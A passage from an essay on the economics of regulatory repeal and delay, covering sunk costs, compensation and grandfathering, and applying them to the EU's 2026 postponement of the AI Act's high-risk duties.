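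Huetteman and Echarte found in *The Economics of Regulatory Repeal and Six Case Studies* that, for five of the six rules they studied, repeal would have lost more than it saved under reasonable assumptions. They also concluded that repeal studies need to account better for sunk costs, sunk benefits and how far companies have complied.

A benefit is sunk in this sense if it will continue without the rule. A railway that has bought stronger tank cars will probably go on using them after repeal, so repeal wouldn't recover the money spent on the cars or remove the protection they provide. A power station, by contrast, could switch off its filter and end the protection. How much protection remains after repeal therefore depends on what companies bought to comply.

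| Type of compliance | What repeal saves | What repeal loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tank cars | The cost of cars that companies have not yet replaced | The protection those replacements would provide |
| Filters on power stations | Running costs and future filters | Protection from both existing and future filters |
| Regular inspections for leaks | The cost of future inspections | The leaks that inspectors would have found |

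Suppose a stronger tank car costs $50,000 more than an ordinary one and prevents $40,000 of harm. If railways have replaced 60% of their cars, repeal will still save a net $10,000 on each of the remaining cars. Past compliance has reduced the total gain from repeal but has not made repeal wrong. A filter is different because it protects people only while someone pays to run it, and running it may be worthwhile even if buying it was a mistake.

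Analysts can also make the mistake of counting companies that never complied with a rule. Repeal saves these companies nothing and removes no protection, because they were not providing any. Resources for the Future recommends excluding them from both the savings and the lost benefits. It also recommends considering partial repeal, because some parts of a rule may be worth keeping when others are not.

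Governments that look only at cost savings may repeal the wrong rules. Repealing EPA's methane rule saved by far the most money of the eight cases the institute compared, but it ranked sixth once the researchers subtracted the lost benefits. The eight cases covered six rules, two of which the institute analysed under different assumptions. Vanderbilt Law School's *A Smarter Approach to Deregulation* describes a similar proposal by Schoonover and Viscusi, who would rank rules by their benefits per dollar of cost and repeal the lowest-ranked first. For a rule already in force, that ranking should count only the costs and benefits that repeal would still change.

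### Compensation and exemptions

Companies that lose money when a law changes often ask for compensation, a delay or an exemption. Louis Kaplow argued against routine compensation in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He compared the risk that a law will change to ordinary business risks, such as a fall in demand. A company that bears either risk itself has a reason to consider it before investing.

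Suppose a company could build a factory for $100m and earn $130m if the law does not change. There is a 40% chance that the government will find the factory's emissions dangerous and ban it, in which case the company will earn nothing. The expected return is $78m, so the company should not build. If the government promised to refund the $100m after a ban, the expected return would rise to $118m, and the company would build. Society would lose $22m on average. Kaplow applied the same reasoning to delays and exemptions, which also protect companies when the law changes.

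His argument also applies to compliance spending. If governments refunded it whenever they repealed a rule, companies would have less reason to look for cheap or adaptable ways to comply with rules that might not last.

The argument is strongest when a change in the law is an improvement. A company that expects the government to repeal a bad rule can save money by holding back on compliance spending, and society benefits. If the rule is good and may disappear only because a new party wins an election, the same caution reduces protection. EPA's reversals on mercury in 2020, 2023 and 2026 each followed a change of administration. Compensating companies would be expensive and would not restore the lost protection. Governments could do more by making it harder to reverse a rule without new evidence.

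In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell asked when a stricter rule should exempt people who had complied with the old one. He argued that an exemption can be right if changing an existing investment would cost more than the harm it would prevent, even though the stricter rule is right for new investments.

Suppose an old type of filter costs $6m and prevents $8m of harm, while a new type costs $10m and prevents $15m. A new factory should install the new type, because its net benefit is $5m rather than $2m. But a factory that already has the old type would pay $10m to prevent another $7m of harm, so the government should exempt it until the old filter wears out. A factory that ignored the old rule and has no filter should install the new type.

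This reason for an exemption passes the invariance test because it depends on how well the old filter works, not on what the factory paid for it. It is also compatible with Kaplow's objection to compensating companies for their losses, for the same reason. But companies that expect an exemption may rush to build with old filters before the new rule takes effect. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting only investments made before they announced the change.

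### The delay to the EU AI Act

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act after many companies had begun preparing for it. The Act imposes extra duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to choose staff and some that control medical devices. Suppliers must, for example, check the quality of their data, keep detailed documents and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start in August 2026 for systems with uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

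In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) linked the start of these duties to the availability of technical standards or other support. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. If it never confirmed this, they would begin in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

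CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the delayed deadline a "moving target" for businesses, because the Commission could start the countdown to it at any time. Businesses also didn't know whether the proposal would pass before the original deadline, so the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised them to keep preparing.

Lawmakers chose fixed deadlines over movable ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The delay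 does not cover the separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

### Who had already paid to prepare

Companies that followed advice like William Fry's were the most likely to have spent money. Organisations that planned to test high-risk systems may also have hired staff and applied for approval. The Commission estimated that its package, which included other changes, would save €297m to €433m, but its summary does not separate companies that had prepared from those that had not. The Commission could have surveyed companies about this, as the British government surveyed manufacturers about the UKCA mark.

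Delay saves much less for a company that has already prepared, since it avoids only running costs. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives a rough figure for these costs of about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system, or about €39,000 per system over the 16-month delay to the first group of duties. If the estimate includes some one-off costs, the saving is smaller for a company that has already paid them.

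Suppose preparing a system costs €200,000 without standards, plus €50,000 to adapt the work when the standards arrive. With standards from the start, preparation would cost €150,000. The table shows future costs for two companies. It leaves out running costs after the delay because they are the same either way.

| | Company that has not prepared | Company that has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | €289,000 | €89,000 |
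| Delay | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| Saving from delay | €139,000 | €39,000 |

For the unprepared company, delay is worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less than about €104,000 of harm a year, while the limit for the prepared company is €29,300. If half of the companies have prepared, the average limit is about €67,000. If a prepared company keeps meeting the duties voluntarily, the delay saves it nothing, but the public loses no protection from its system.

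### Whether missing standards justified the delay

A company that follows an official standard can presume that it has met the corresponding legal duty. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires, and may have to redo the work later. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest were still in development.

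The missing standards were therefore a fairly good reason to wait, because having them could make compliance cheaper and more consistent. Many countries were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the duties, and starting on time would have brought less protection if nobody was ready to check compliance.

But these problems did not affect every duty equally. A company can record how it built a system, or name the person responsible for overseeing it, without a European standard. The EU could have started the simpler duties on time and delayed the rest, or started them all and waived fines for companies that had made a reasonable effort. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and thought there were no alternatives that it "could meaningfully" test and compare. A partial delay was an obvious alternative, and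 comparing it with a full delay would have required the Commission to estimate what protection the public would lose, which the savings figure leaves out.

The fixed dates may not solve the problem either. If companies need six months to apply a standard, as the Commission's proposal implied, the remaining standards for the first group of systems must be ready by early June 2027. The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. If they miss this one too, companies can argue for another delay on the same grounds.

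In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU postponed its faults instead of correcting them. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If the duties cost more than they are worth, postponing them for 16 months leaves most of the loss in place. But the EU did make some substantive changes. For example, it narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk for that reason. Companies that had prepared such systems for the stricter duties have lost money, but under the decision rule that loss is no reason to keep the duties.

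### Why companies may wait next time

The delay rewarded companies that had waited. In the example above, a company that prepared early will spend €250,000 in total, while one that waits for the standards will spend €150,000. Preparing early might have been the right decision at the time, because nobody could be sure that the delay would pass. But when the next deadline approaches, companies will remember that waiting cost less.

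Suppose preparing early costs a company €250,000 whether or not the EU postpones the deadline. Waiting costs €150,000 if the EU postpones it, but €300,000 if it doesn't, because the company has to rush. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of a delay is above one in three. If its estimate rises from 20% to 50%, it will switch from preparing early to waiting.

If enough companies do this, they could bring about the delay they expect. Lawmakers would again face an unprepared industry shortly before the deadline, and postponing it might again look like the better choice. Kydland and Prescott described this problem using the example of houses on a flood plain. The European Union said that one aim of the 2026 changes was to avoid further delays, but companies have little reason to rely on that unless the standards arrive in time.

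It is too early to know how much the delay has changed companies' behaviour. Researchers could ask suppliers how likely another postponement seems and whether they have cut their spending on preparation. They could also compare companies that had finished preparing by July 2026 with similar ones that had not. If the early group is now slower to prepare for other laws, lawmakers should weigh that harm from the delay before postponing anything else.

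Kaplow's argument suggests that refunding the early companies would encourage them to prepare without considering whether a rule will last. Accepting their existing work would be cheaper. If a company prepared its documents carefully before the standards existed, regulators could let it keep them for a few years, unless they have a gap that affects safety. Shavell's reasoning supports this exemption when redoing the documents would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Early companies would then save the €50,000 they would otherwise spend adapting their work, and waiting would be cheaper only if the chance of a delay exceeded two in three.

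The Act already has a broader exemption that discourages early compliance. If a supplier has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay gives suppliers of systems in the first group another 16 months to qualify. A supplier could release a system in November 2027 and sell it for years under the old rules. It would also have a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that made the system safer, because a significant design change would make the system subject to the new duties. Shavell's argument justifies exempting an existing system that would be expensive to change, but it gives much less support to exempting one released just before the deadline, when the supplier could still have designed it to comply.
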